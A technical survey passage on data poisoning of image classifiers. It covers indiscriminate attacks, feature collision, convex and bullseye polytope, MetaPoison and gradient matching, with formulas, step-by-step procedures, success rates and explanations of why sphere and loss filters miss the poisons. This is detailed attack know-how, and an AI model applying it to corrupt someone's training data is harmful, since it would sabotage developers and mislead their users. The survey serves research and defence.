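Early attacks were weak. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treated poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Its method generates tens of thousands of poisoned points together instead of one by one. With 3% poison, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for a small image network on MNIST and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Even with as much poison as clean data, the MNIST network lost only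 4.8 points.

Some of this weakness came from the attack itself. With the same 3% of poison, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on the MNIST network and 13.7 on ResNet-18. Its poison was designed to steer training toward damaged weights, which the researchers had made by directly altering a trained network.

These stronger results on MNIST relied partly on pixel values outside the range of the clean images, which a simple range check would catch. Keeping the poison within that range reduced the MNIST network's accuracy loss from 9.6 points to 5.9. Adding Sever, a defence that removes training examples whose gradients stand out from the rest, reduced it to 4.4.

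The threshold $\tau$ is also less exact for networks, where staying above it is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues predicted success using values from the two-class formula, but the minimum they can prove for ten classes is about four times lower.

### Poison made afresh at every training step

An attacker with continuous access to training can do much more damage. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance level (10%) with poison making up as little as 1% of each training batch.

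Their method borrows from attacks on distributed learning, where several computers each calculate a gradient and send it to a central server. A malicious computer can send any gradient it likes and wreck the model. A data poisoner can only send examples, so the researchers searched for images whose gradients imitate a malicious one. At each training step, the attacker does the following:

1. Read the network's current weights and calculate gradients on a separate set of clean images.
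2. Choose a malicious gradient. The most successful choice against this network was $g_{\text{atk}} = \bar g - z\sigma$, where $\bar g$ is the average clean gradient, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each of its entries, and $z$ sets how far to deviate.
3. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images until their average gradient is as close as possible to $g_{\text{atk}}$, keeping every pixel within its valid range.
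4. Add the images to the batch that the network is about to train on.

The imitation generally can't be exact, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers and the network has 1.6 million weights, so most gradients don't correspond to any image. The imitation was still close enough to make training diverge in three of four runs with 1% poison.

That result depended on plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights against the average gradient of each batch. With Adam, a common method that rescales each step, the attack mainly slowed training. Clean training reached its best accuracy of 67% after 4 epochs (passes through the data), while training with 20% poison took 17 to 34 epochs to reach its best accuracy of 61% or 62%. Sending the malicious gradients directly, instead of through images, reduced accuracy to chance under Adam too, so the attack was limited by the step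 that turns gradients into images. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, also fell to chance under Adam, but only with much more poison.

The attacker needs far more access than someone who posts images online and waits for a company to collect them. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and the weights at every step, has clean data from the same source and can add new poison to every batch, but can't see the clean images in the current batch. They call this a worst-case model and say it is impractical for now. The attacker also has to make more images than the 1% figure suggests. Over the full 50 epochs, fresh poison in every batch would add up to about half as many images as the clean training set contains.

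The only filter they tested was MultiKrum, which compares the gradients in a batch and discards those far from the rest. They designed their strongest attack to get past it. With MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% bad gradients and poison making up 5% of the batch, about 91% of the poison passed and accuracy fell drastically. However, poison that passed the filter did not always succeed, and MultiKrum generally made the network more robust.

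The researchers did not test the poison against any filter that examines the training data, such as a sphere, nearest-neighbour or loss filter. The poison images had to have valid pixel values but didn't have to resemble real photographs. The attack became less effective when each one had to stay very close to a real image. The experiments therefore show how much a few images can influence a network, but not that those images could evade a sanitization filter.

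## How can a correctly labelled image cause one chosen error?

An attacker can sometimes make a network misclassify one chosen image by adding a single image to its training data, even if the added image looks normal and has the correct label. This attack doesn't require fresh poison in every batch, and the network does about as well as before on everything else.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe such an attack, called feature collision, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The target $t$ is an image that the network will classify after training, such as a photograph of a fish. The base $b$ is an image from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target, such as dogs. The attacker alters the dog photograph slightly and posts it online, where someone collecting training data may find it and correctly label it a dog.

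The attacker can't alter the target image or choose any labels. They need to know the network's weights, but not the rest of the training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker has the weights, because many developers build on published networks.

### Making two images collide

The last hidden layer of a network turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, its feature vector $f(x)$. The final layer is a linear classifier that receives only these numbers. Feature collision searches for a poison $p$ with nearly the same feature vector as the target and nearly the same pixels as the base:

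$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

When the first term is small, the final layer receives nearly the same feature vector for the poison as for the target. If the second term is also small, the poison still looks like the original dog, so a person will label it a dog. A larger $\beta$ keeps the poison closer to the original photograph but makes its feature vector match the target's less closely.

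Both terms can be small at once because the network discards most of the detail in an image. InceptionV3, the network in the main experiment, normally reduces an image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, to 2,048 features. Images that look nothing alike can therefore have almost the same feature vector. A network trained on clean data would classify the finished poison as a fish, which makes the poison an adversarial example.

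The search starts at $b$ and repeats two steps, where $\lambda$ is the step size:

1. Change the pixels to bring the feature vector closer to the target's: $\hat x_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1}) - f(t)\|_2^2$.
2. Pull the pixels back towards the base: $x_i = (\hat x_i + \lambda\beta b)/(1+\lambda\beta)$.

If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.1, for example, the second step moves every pixel one eleventh of the way back to its original value. In the main experiment, the search stopped after 1,000 rounds or once the two feature vectors were less than 3 units apart. No two training images had feature vectors closer than that.

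### Why one image is enough when the features are frozen

Developers with little data often use transfer learning, in which they take a trained network, freeze all its layers except the last, and train that layer on their own images. This training doesn't change the feature vector that the attacker gave the poison.

Suppose the final layer gives an image the score $w^\top f(x) + c$ and predicts "dog" when the score is positive. If training fits the poison with a margin $m$, meaning that its score is $m$, the target's score is

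$$w^\top f(t) + c \;=\; m + w^\top\big(f(t) - f(p)\big) \;\ge\; m - \|w\|_2\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|_2$$

The network therefore classifies the target as a dog whenever $\|w\|_2\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|_2 < m$. Dividing both sides by $\|w\|_2$ shows that the target takes the poison's label if it is closer to the poison than the decision boundary is.

For example, if the weights have length 0.5 and the two feature vectors are 3 units apart, the scores differ by at most 1.5. If the poison scores 2, which is an 88% probability of "dog", the target must score at least 0.5, which is a 62% probability. The target scores that low only if the difference between the vectors points directly against the weights. A difference of the same size in a random direction would typically change the score by about 0.03.

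The argument holds only if the final layer fits the poison, even though the poison lies among images of fish. In the main experiment this was certain, because the final layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples. Each example gives one linear equation for the weights. With fewer equations than weights, an exact solution exists if the equations are independent, so some set of weights fits every example, whatever its label. A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the margin is wide enough to include the target, so that had to be tested.

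Shafahi and colleagues also used the Dogfish task. They took each of 1,099 test images in turn as the target, made one poison for it and retrained the final layer. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at most. RONI checks for a drop in average performance, so it would have little to detect. The error rate also stayed far below the 10% limit that Steinhardt and colleagues had certified for Dogfish.

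The poison turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. A boundary can turn this far with few new errors if it turns mainly towards directions in which the clean images hardly vary. When the researchers added a third class, cats, the attack also worked on all 100 targets tried. The extra class gave the final layer three times as many weights for about one and a half times as many examples. But Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success isn't generally possible in transfer learning.

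An earlier attack on the same task and network succeeded less often. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) altered an existing training image in small steps and retrained the final layer after each step. They used the same kind of influence calculation that Koh and colleagues later used against linear classifiers. For 335 of the 591 targets (57%), altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to change the prediction. Altering two images raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten changed the prediction for all but one target.

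The comparison isn't exact, since Shafahi and colleagues added an image instead of altering one and used a different set of targets. But a looser pixel limit doesn't explain the difference, because feature collision still succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 of its 255 brightness levels, the limit Shafahi and colleagues took from the earlier work. A likelier reason is that feature collision moves the image directly toward the target's position, while the influence calculation only estimates which small change would help most under the current weights.

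The influence attack could also work on several targets at once. Koh and Liang altered one training image to raise the average loss on 30 photographs of Koh's dog in various poses, and the network then misclassified 16 of them.

### When every layer trains

Feature collision is much weaker if the developer trains the whole network, because $f$ then changes. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, already trained to classify CIFAR-10. They made one poisoned frog image to attack an airplane image, then trained all the layers for ten more passes through the data.

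Before this training, the poison and the airplane had almost the same feature vector. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the final boundary had barely moved. The collision had exploited flaws in how the early layers extract features. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrected those flaws, so the two images were no longer close enough for the margin argument to apply.

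To prevent this separation, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before the search:

$$b \;\leftarrow\; \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the target contributes 30% of every pixel, so the poison shares visual detail with the target that the early layers can't easily separate. The researchers also used many different bases, so the network would have to distinguish the target from all of them at once.

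Fifty such poisons, 0.1% of the training set, made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. This time the boundary did not move, and training pulled the target into the dog region of feature space along with the poisons. In a separate test, the attack failed when the researchers left out any one of the overlay, the varied bases or the search for a collision. Using a single base failed because training on repeated altered copies of one image made the network robust to the alterations.

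The attack's success also depends on the target. Attacks using poisoned frog images succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. Such outliers lie far from other images of their class, so few clean examples nearby keep the boundary from moving.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They trained clean networks from many random starting points and recorded how often the networks labelled each test image correctly during training. Images with unsteady predictions were the easiest to poison, with an average success rate of about 94%. On images that the networks classified steadily, average success was as low as 47%, depending on the class. Much of this evidence comes from attacks on networks trained from scratch.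 Xu and colleagues argue that averages over random targets hide how often attacks fail on difficult ones, and that defenders could use the same measurement to decide which images most need protection.

The fifty-poison attack also depends heavily on how the developer trains. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced a version of it in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* and then changed one condition at a time:

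| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, with randomly cropped and flipped training images | 51% |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 of 255 levels | 7% |
| Target image flipped left to right after the attack | 7% |
| ResNet-18 in place of AlexNet | 4% |

The pixel limit matters so much partly because a 30% overlay can change a pixel by up to 76 levels. Shafahi and colleagues say people often fail to notice an overlay this strong, but they admit the poisoned frogs didn't always look clean. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a poisoned cat that is no longer recognizable.

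### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't know the developer's network can make the poison's features nearly match the target's in several substitute networks and hope that the match carries over. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) found two problems with this. Two images with nearly the same features in one network may have very different features in another. Matching hundreds or thousands of features in many networks at once also tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poison, such as a fish's tail in a photograph of a hook.

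The convex polytope attack instead uses several poisons and places their feature vectors around the target's. If the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label also gives the target that label. The attack relies on this guarantee, which holds only when the target's vector is such an average.

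One direction follows from the classifier's scores. If $f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j)$, then

$$w^\top f(t) + c \;=\; \sum_j c_j\,\big(w^\top f(p_j) + c\big)$$

and an average of positive scores is positive. A target halfway between poisons that score 1 and 3 scores 2, however far away they are. For the other direction, suppose the target lies outside the set of all such averages. Draw a line from the target to the nearest point in that set. A flat boundary across the middle of this line puts the target on one side and all the poisons on the other, so at least one linear classifier would separate them.

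With $m$ substitute networks $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and $k$ poisons, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{c_j^{(i)}\}} \;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j)\big\|_2^2}{\|f_i(t)\|_2^2}$$

subject to $c_j^{(i)} \ge 0$, $\sum_j c_j^{(i)} = 1$ and $\|p_j - b_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which limits the change to any pixel. The averaging weights can differ between networks, so no poison has to match the target in any of them. The algorithm finds the best averaging weights for the current poisons, takes one gradient step on the pixels, clips any change that is too large, and repeats. It also switches off random parts of the substitute networks during the search, which has a similar effect to using more networks.

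In the main tests on CIFAR-10, developers trained a final layer on 500 images, including five poisoned images of ships meant to get a frog classified as a ship. The attacker used 18 substitute networks and could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range. Convex polytope succeeded in at least about half of the trials against most networks, including types of network that weren't among the substitutes. Feature collision didn't succeed in more than 50% of trials against any network.

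When training updated all the layers, surrounding the target with poisons in only the last hidden layer almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% against network types that the attacker had used as substitutes. The poisons rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from those of the substitutes.

### Putting the target in the middle

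*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) addresses a weakness in convex polytope. Once the target is anywhere inside the surrounded region, the objective is zero and the search does not move it further in. Suppose two poisons lie at 0 and 10 on a line, with the target at 9.5. In another network, the target might shift by 1 unit relative to the poisons and end up outside. A target at 5 would still be between them after the same shift.

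Bullseye polytope therefore fixes every averaging weight at $1/k$:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}} \;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(p_j)\big\|_2^2}{\|f_i(t)\|_2^2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p_j - b_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Weighting the poisons equally keeps the target near their centre. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of unequal weights and found that the more even ones generally worked better.

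Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation. With frozen features and five poisons, bullseye polytope took 47 minutes on average to run 4,000 rounds, compared with 1,002 minutes for convex polytope. With ten poisons and 800 rounds, bullseye polytope took 7 minutes and succeeded in 57.75% of trials, while convex polytope took 603 minutes and succeeded in 51.25%. When every layer was trained, the lead in success rate grew to 26.75 percentage points for a version of bullseye polytope that averages three random draws of each substitute network. That version took 98 minutes, compared with 1,180 for convex polytope.

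Both attacks need substitutes that resemble the developer's network. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on entirely different images from the same collection, success fell to between 20% and 25% for both. They traced most failures to clean images of the target's own class that lay very close to the target. Some poisons then received the target's original label, which broke the condition that all poisons keep their own. Adding poisons helped, but allowing pixel changes larger than about 5% of the pixel range made little further difference.

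An attacker who wants to hide a physical object also needs the attack to work on different photographs of it. Bullseye polytope can do this by targeting the average feature vector of several photographs. With five views of a car, the attack worked on about 50% of the views the attacker had not used, more than 16 percentage points higher than with one view.

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared all three attacks under the same conditions, with frozen features and pixel changes limited to 8 levels. The attacker had access to one network, and the developer used either that network or a different one. On CIFAR-10, 25 of the 2,500 training images were poisons. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, the attacker could poison 250 images.

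| Attack | CIFAR-10, same network | CIFAR-10, different network | Tiny ImageNet, same network | Tiny ImageNet, different network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Bullseye polytope probably did so well on a known network because its poisons only have to match the target on average. With such a tight pixel limit, a single poison may not get close enough to the target for a collision, but the errors of 25 poisons can cancel out. None of the attacks transferred well here, whereas Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute networks and allowed pixel changes about three times as large. All three attacks succeeded in less than 3% of trials on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, so attackers need a different method for those networks.

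More recent tests also favour bullseye polytope on known networks. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) put 500 poisons in the full CIFAR-10 training set. With frozen features and no defence, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials and feature collision in 15% to 35%, depending on the limit on pixel changes.

### Where the poison looks normal

A well-made poison of this kind is an inlier in pixel space. Koh and Liang changed training images by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and its class centroid. A sphere filter on raw pixels would therefore give the poison almost the same score as the original photograph.

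The label is also normal, as long as the picture remains recognizable. Large pixel changes can make the picture look suspicious, and Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their usual limit on those changes leaves visible noise. But people are poor at spotting subtler changes. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 kinds of attack and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered features and correct labels.

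In the feature space of a network trained on clean data, the same image is unusual for its label. Koh and Liang's changes moved images in this space by about the average distance to a class centroid, and a feature collision places the poison among images of the target's class. The poison may have close neighbours, so a filter that measures only the distance to them may keep it. But many of those neighbours have a different label, and some defences check for this mismatch. Poisons that surround a target can lie farther from it, so they need not be as deep inside the target's class.

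A loss filter would catch a feature-collision poison if it used a final layer trained only on clean images. Normally, though, the layer has been trained on the poison too and fits it almost perfectly, so its loss is low. If training updates every layer, even the poison's feature vector can become normal for its class, as happened when the poisoned frog image's features moved back among those of the other frogs.

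## How does gradient matching poison a network trained from scratch?

Feature collision fails on a network trained from scratch because the features form during training, so the attacker has no fixed feature space to aim at. An attacker can instead look for small pixel changes that make the finished network misclassify the target, however its features develop. Gradient matching finds such changes with little compute. It alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on a mislabelled copy of the target would.

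### Optimising through training

Let $t$ be the target image and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong label that the attacker wants the network to give it. The attacker picks a change $\Delta_i$ for each of $P$ training images, out of $N$ in total, and leaves the others alone:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell(\hat\theta(\Delta);\, t, y_{\text{adv}}) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;\, x_i+\Delta_i,\, y_i), \quad \|\Delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

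The labels $y_i$ stay as they were, and no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$ levels.

This is a bilevel problem like the one Koh and colleagues faced with linear classifiers, but it is much harder for a deep network. With an SVM, the attacker can calculate how the single minimum shifts when a poisoned point moves. A deep network has no single minimum, so the attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through every training step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that the most direct way to do this would require terabytes of storage even for a toy network trained on MNIST. The attacker also usually doesn't know the network's random starting weights or the order of its training images, so a solution worked out for one training run may fail on the next.

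### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found an approximation that works. Instead of following the whole of training, the attacker looks only two steps ahead. Starting from some weights $\theta_0$, with training loss $L$ and step size $\alpha$, the attacker calculates

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla L(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla L(\theta_1)$$

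and then changes the poisoned pixels in the direction that most reduces the attacker's loss, $\ell(\theta_2; t, y_{\text{adv}})$.

Poison made this way for a single network does not work on a freshly trained one, so the attacker uses 24 networks at different stages of training, from the beginning to 23 epochs in, and averages their results before each change to the pixels. Between changes, every network trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any network that finishes its schedule restarts from new random weights. In one test, these restarts raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Looking only one step ahead produced worse poison than looking two to nine steps ahead, all of which worked about equally well.

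Two training steps are far too few to make a network misclassify the target. In one example, with poisoned frog images and an airplane as the target, the attacker's average loss after two steps fell from about 9 to 4, but the attack succeeds only when the loss is below zero. The poison has a similar small effect throughout training, however, and these effects add up. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features of one successfully attacked network, the target moved steadily from its own class to the poison's class during training.

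With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (500 images), the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the network and the two classes involved. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. Each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 levels, plus a slight shift of colours. The attack also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users can't see the network or training method. Poisoning 0.5% of the data succeeded there in more than 15% of trials. Accuracy on other images hardly changed, and the training curves of clean and poisoned networks were indistinguishable.

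The method takes a lot of computation, equivalent to 8,893 epochs of ordinary training according to *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020). Each of 60 pixel updates takes the equivalent of six epochs on each of 24 networks, for a total of 8,640, and preparing the networks adds 253. Training 24 networks for 0 to 23 epochs should add 276 instead, but this barely changes the total. Huang and colleagues report that the method takes about 6 hours on one graphics processor. The two figures agree if an epoch takes 2.4 seconds, which is plausible for a small network and small images. For ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Geiping and colleagues estimate that the method would take more than 500 days on one processor.

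### Imitating a mislabelled target

Geiping and colleagues begin with what an unconstrained attacker would do, which is simply to put the target in the training set with the wrong label. Deep networks can fit almost any training data, so the network would learn the wrong label. At each step, the mislabelled image would contribute the gradient

$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta;\, t, y_{\text{adv}})$$

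Training uses the target image only through the gradient it contributes. Other images that contribute the same gradient have the same effect on the weights, and they can look nothing like the target.

The attacker therefore wants the poison's total gradient, $g_p(\theta) = \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i+\Delta_i, y_i)$, to imitate $g_{\text{adv}}$. Gradients vary greatly in size over the course of training, so matching their size at every stage isn't feasible. The attack matches only their direction, by minimising

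$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)^\top g_p(\theta)}{\|g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\,\|g_p(\theta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision concerns only the output of the last hidden layer.

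The full procedure is as follows.

1. Take one network that has already been through training on clean data, and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose $P$ training images whose correct label is $y_{\text{adv}}$. To have an otter classified as a Labrador, for example, choose photographs of Labradors.
3. Give each image a random change within the pixel limit.
4. Shift, crop and perhaps flip each altered image at random, as developers commonly do to training images. This practice is called data augmentation.
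5. Calculate $\mathcal{B}$ and adjust the pixels to reduce it, then cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until they have run 250 times.
7. Start again from step 3 with new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set of images with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The attacker needs to know the type of network but not its starting weights or the order of its training data. Once a trained network is available, the calculation uses only the poisoned images, not the rest of the training set. It also takes much less computation than looking ahead through training steps. Eight runs of 250 steps on 500 images process a million images, as many as 20 epochs of CIFAR-10, although each step takes more computation than an ordinary training step because it has to differentiate a gradient.

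Step 4 strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, with 1% poison and a pixel limit of 16, the attack always succeeded against developers who didn't use augmentation. When the developer did use it, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time if the attacker hadn't allowed for it and 91% if the attacker had. An attacker can also match gradients in several networks at once, as with convex polytope, but augmentation gave much of the same benefit for less work. Stopping after 50 steps cut success to 40%, and matching the size of the gradients as well as their direction cut it to 61%. Matching the size helped only in unusually thin networks.

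### Why a shared direction is enough

Suppose a linear classifier has two weights, $\theta = (1, 0)$, and trains with the logistic loss. The target, at $(-1, 2)$, scores $-1$, so the classifier correctly labels it negative. The attacker wants it labeled positive, and the attacker's loss at these weights is 1.31.

A clean positive image at $(1, 0.4)$ has a gradient whose cosine with $g_{\text{adv}}$ is $-0.08$, so training on it pushes the target slightly further from the positive label. The attacker changes the image's second feature from 0.4 to 1, which raises the cosine to 0.32. The second weight is zero, so the image's score and loss stay the same, and a filter that scored it with these weights would not detect the change.

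A training step of size 1 on the altered image changes the weights to $(1.27, 0.27)$. The target's score rises to $-0.73$ and the attacker's loss falls to 1.12. After nine such steps, the target's score is just above zero, so the classifier labels the target positive. The training data never included the target, and the altered image stayed on the correct side of the boundary throughout.

Geiping and colleagues state the general rule in a proposition that they call "adversarial descent". Write $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's loss, $L$ for the training loss, $\alpha_k$ for the size of training step $k$ and $\gamma_k$ for the angle between the gradients of the two losses at that step. Let $\Lambda$ limit how fast the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ can change. The attacker's loss falls at step $k$ if

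$$\alpha_k \Lambda \;<\; \beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|}$$

for some fixed $\beta$ below 1. In words, an ordinary training step also helps the attacker if the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart and the step is short enough. A longer step could overshoot, because the attacker's loss may curve upwards again. The first step in the example meets the condition, since the left side is 1.25 and the right side is $1.36\beta$. (The main text of *Witches' Brew* prints the ratio upside down, but the proof has it the right way up.)

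The second half of the proposition is that the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards. This does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, since the loss could level off while the network still classifies the target correctly.

The assumption about the cosine is also strong. The attack aligns the gradients at the weights of the attacker's own trained network, but the proposition requires them to stay aligned throughout the training of a different network that starts from random weights. Also, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of all the training data, of which the poison is perhaps 1%, so clean images can counteract it. In the example, a single clean positive image at $(1, 0)$ in the same batch would exactly cancel the poison's effect on the target at the first step.

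The evidence for the assumption is therefore mostly experimental. Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine between $g_{\text{adv}}$ and whole-batch gradients while training a ResNet-18. Early in training, the cosine was positive with or without poison. It then turned negative on clean data, so training increasingly worked against the attacker, but on poisoned data its average stayed positive to the end.

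### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and poison class, made 500 poisoned images for each, and trained eight new networks on each resulting training set. They counted an attack as successful only when the network gave the target the label the attacker had chosen. To compare methods fairly, they ran the same procedure with the feature collision and bullseye polytope objectives in place of $\mathcal{B}$.

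| Method | Small network, pixel limit 32 | ResNet-18, pixel limit 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

MetaPoison's figure for the small network comes from a pixel limit of 16, where it did better than at 32. Each figure is based on only ten targets, and some have standard errors above 10 percentage points, but the gap on ResNet-18 is far too large to be chance. Feature matching works tolerably on a shallow network but hardly at all on a deep one. Accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points.

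One set of poisons can attack several targets at once, but less reliably. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four.

Gradient matching was also the first method to poison networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet. Making the poison took less than four hours of processor time, and the attacker could use a published network instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues compromised a ResNet-34 by changing 0.1% of the images, with no pixel changed by more than 8 levels. Attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded 80% of the time with only 0.05% of the images changed. In attacks on Cloud AutoML with a pixel limit of 32 levels, the attacker's label was the top prediction in one run out of five and among the top five in every run.

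The attacker's task is harder than these percentages suggest. All the poison comes from one class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so 0.1% of the data is roughly every image in that class. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is a tenth of a class. To see where such images might come from, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names. Among the first 100 results for each name, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 images. They conclude that an attacker who poisoned a tenth of one ImageNet class would control only 0.01% of the data, far less than most experiments assume.

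The attacker doesn't need the developer to collect every poisoned image, though. All five attempted attacks still succeeded when the developer trained on a random half of the poisoned ImageNet data, and three of the five succeeded with only 30% of it. Random removal leaves the proportion of poison unchanged, so these results don't resolve the doubt about controlling most of a class.

### Why centroid and loss filters have little to act on

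As with feature collision, a sphere filter on raw pixels can barely detect changes this small. Suppose a typical pixel in a clean image differs from its class average by 50 levels. If the attacker changes every pixel by the full 8 levels, in a pattern unrelated to the image, the distance to the class centroid is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 + (8/50)^2}$, an increase of about 1.3%. With a limit of 16 levels, the increase is about 5%. Among ordinary images of the same class, this distance varies by much more than that.

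The strongest attacks on SVMs used a decoy to get poison past the loss filter. Gradient matching doesn't need one, because the labels are correct. A network should fit a slightly altered photo of a Labrador labeled "Labrador" as well as it fits any other Labrador photo. The networks that Huang and colleagues trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data fit nearly the whole training set, which leaves a loss filter little difference in loss to rank examples by.

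The poisoned images are alike in the direction they push the weights, which neither filter measures. Filters that use a network's internal features draw on more information, but Geiping and colleagues found one that did little better than deleting images at random.

### How success changes under standard conditions

A 90% success rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested gradient matching in the train-from-scratch part of their benchmark. The attacker uses a ResNet-18 to make 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8. The developer trains with augmentation for 200 epochs, and each success rate is an average over 100 trials with different targets.

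Under these conditions, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18. Against two other kinds of image network, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, it succeeded in 25% and 8%. Its average across the three was 26%, and no other attack in the comparison averaged more than 3%. The pixel limit was half that used for the 90% result, and training lasted five times as long. Either difference could explain the lower success rate. An independent run of the attack on CIFAR-10, in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), succeeded in 35 of 100 tests.

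An attacker who doesn't know the developer's network can partly make up for this by matching gradients in several networks at once. When Geiping and colleagues repeated the benchmark this way with six networks, two of each kind, the success rate against VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%, and the average rose to 41%.

The ranking of attacks isn't stable across datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, with 250 poisoned images, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and gradient matching in 32%. With only 25 trials of each, that order could easily be chance, but bullseye polytope's rise from 2% on CIFAR-10 to 44% is unlikely to be. The public leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues keep for the benchmark also has gradient matching first on CIFAR-10 and bullseye polytope first on Tiny ImageNet.

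Researchers usually measure an attacker's budget as the percentage of data poisoned, but this can be misleading. In tests on networks that were already trained, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the percentage at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. Which of two attacks does better at 1% poison can therefore depend on the size of the data set.

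### Easy and hard targets

Success also varies widely from one target to the next. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack the first 100 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set, trying each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were close to average. All eight networks gave the wrong label in 59% of attacks, while at most three did in 17%.

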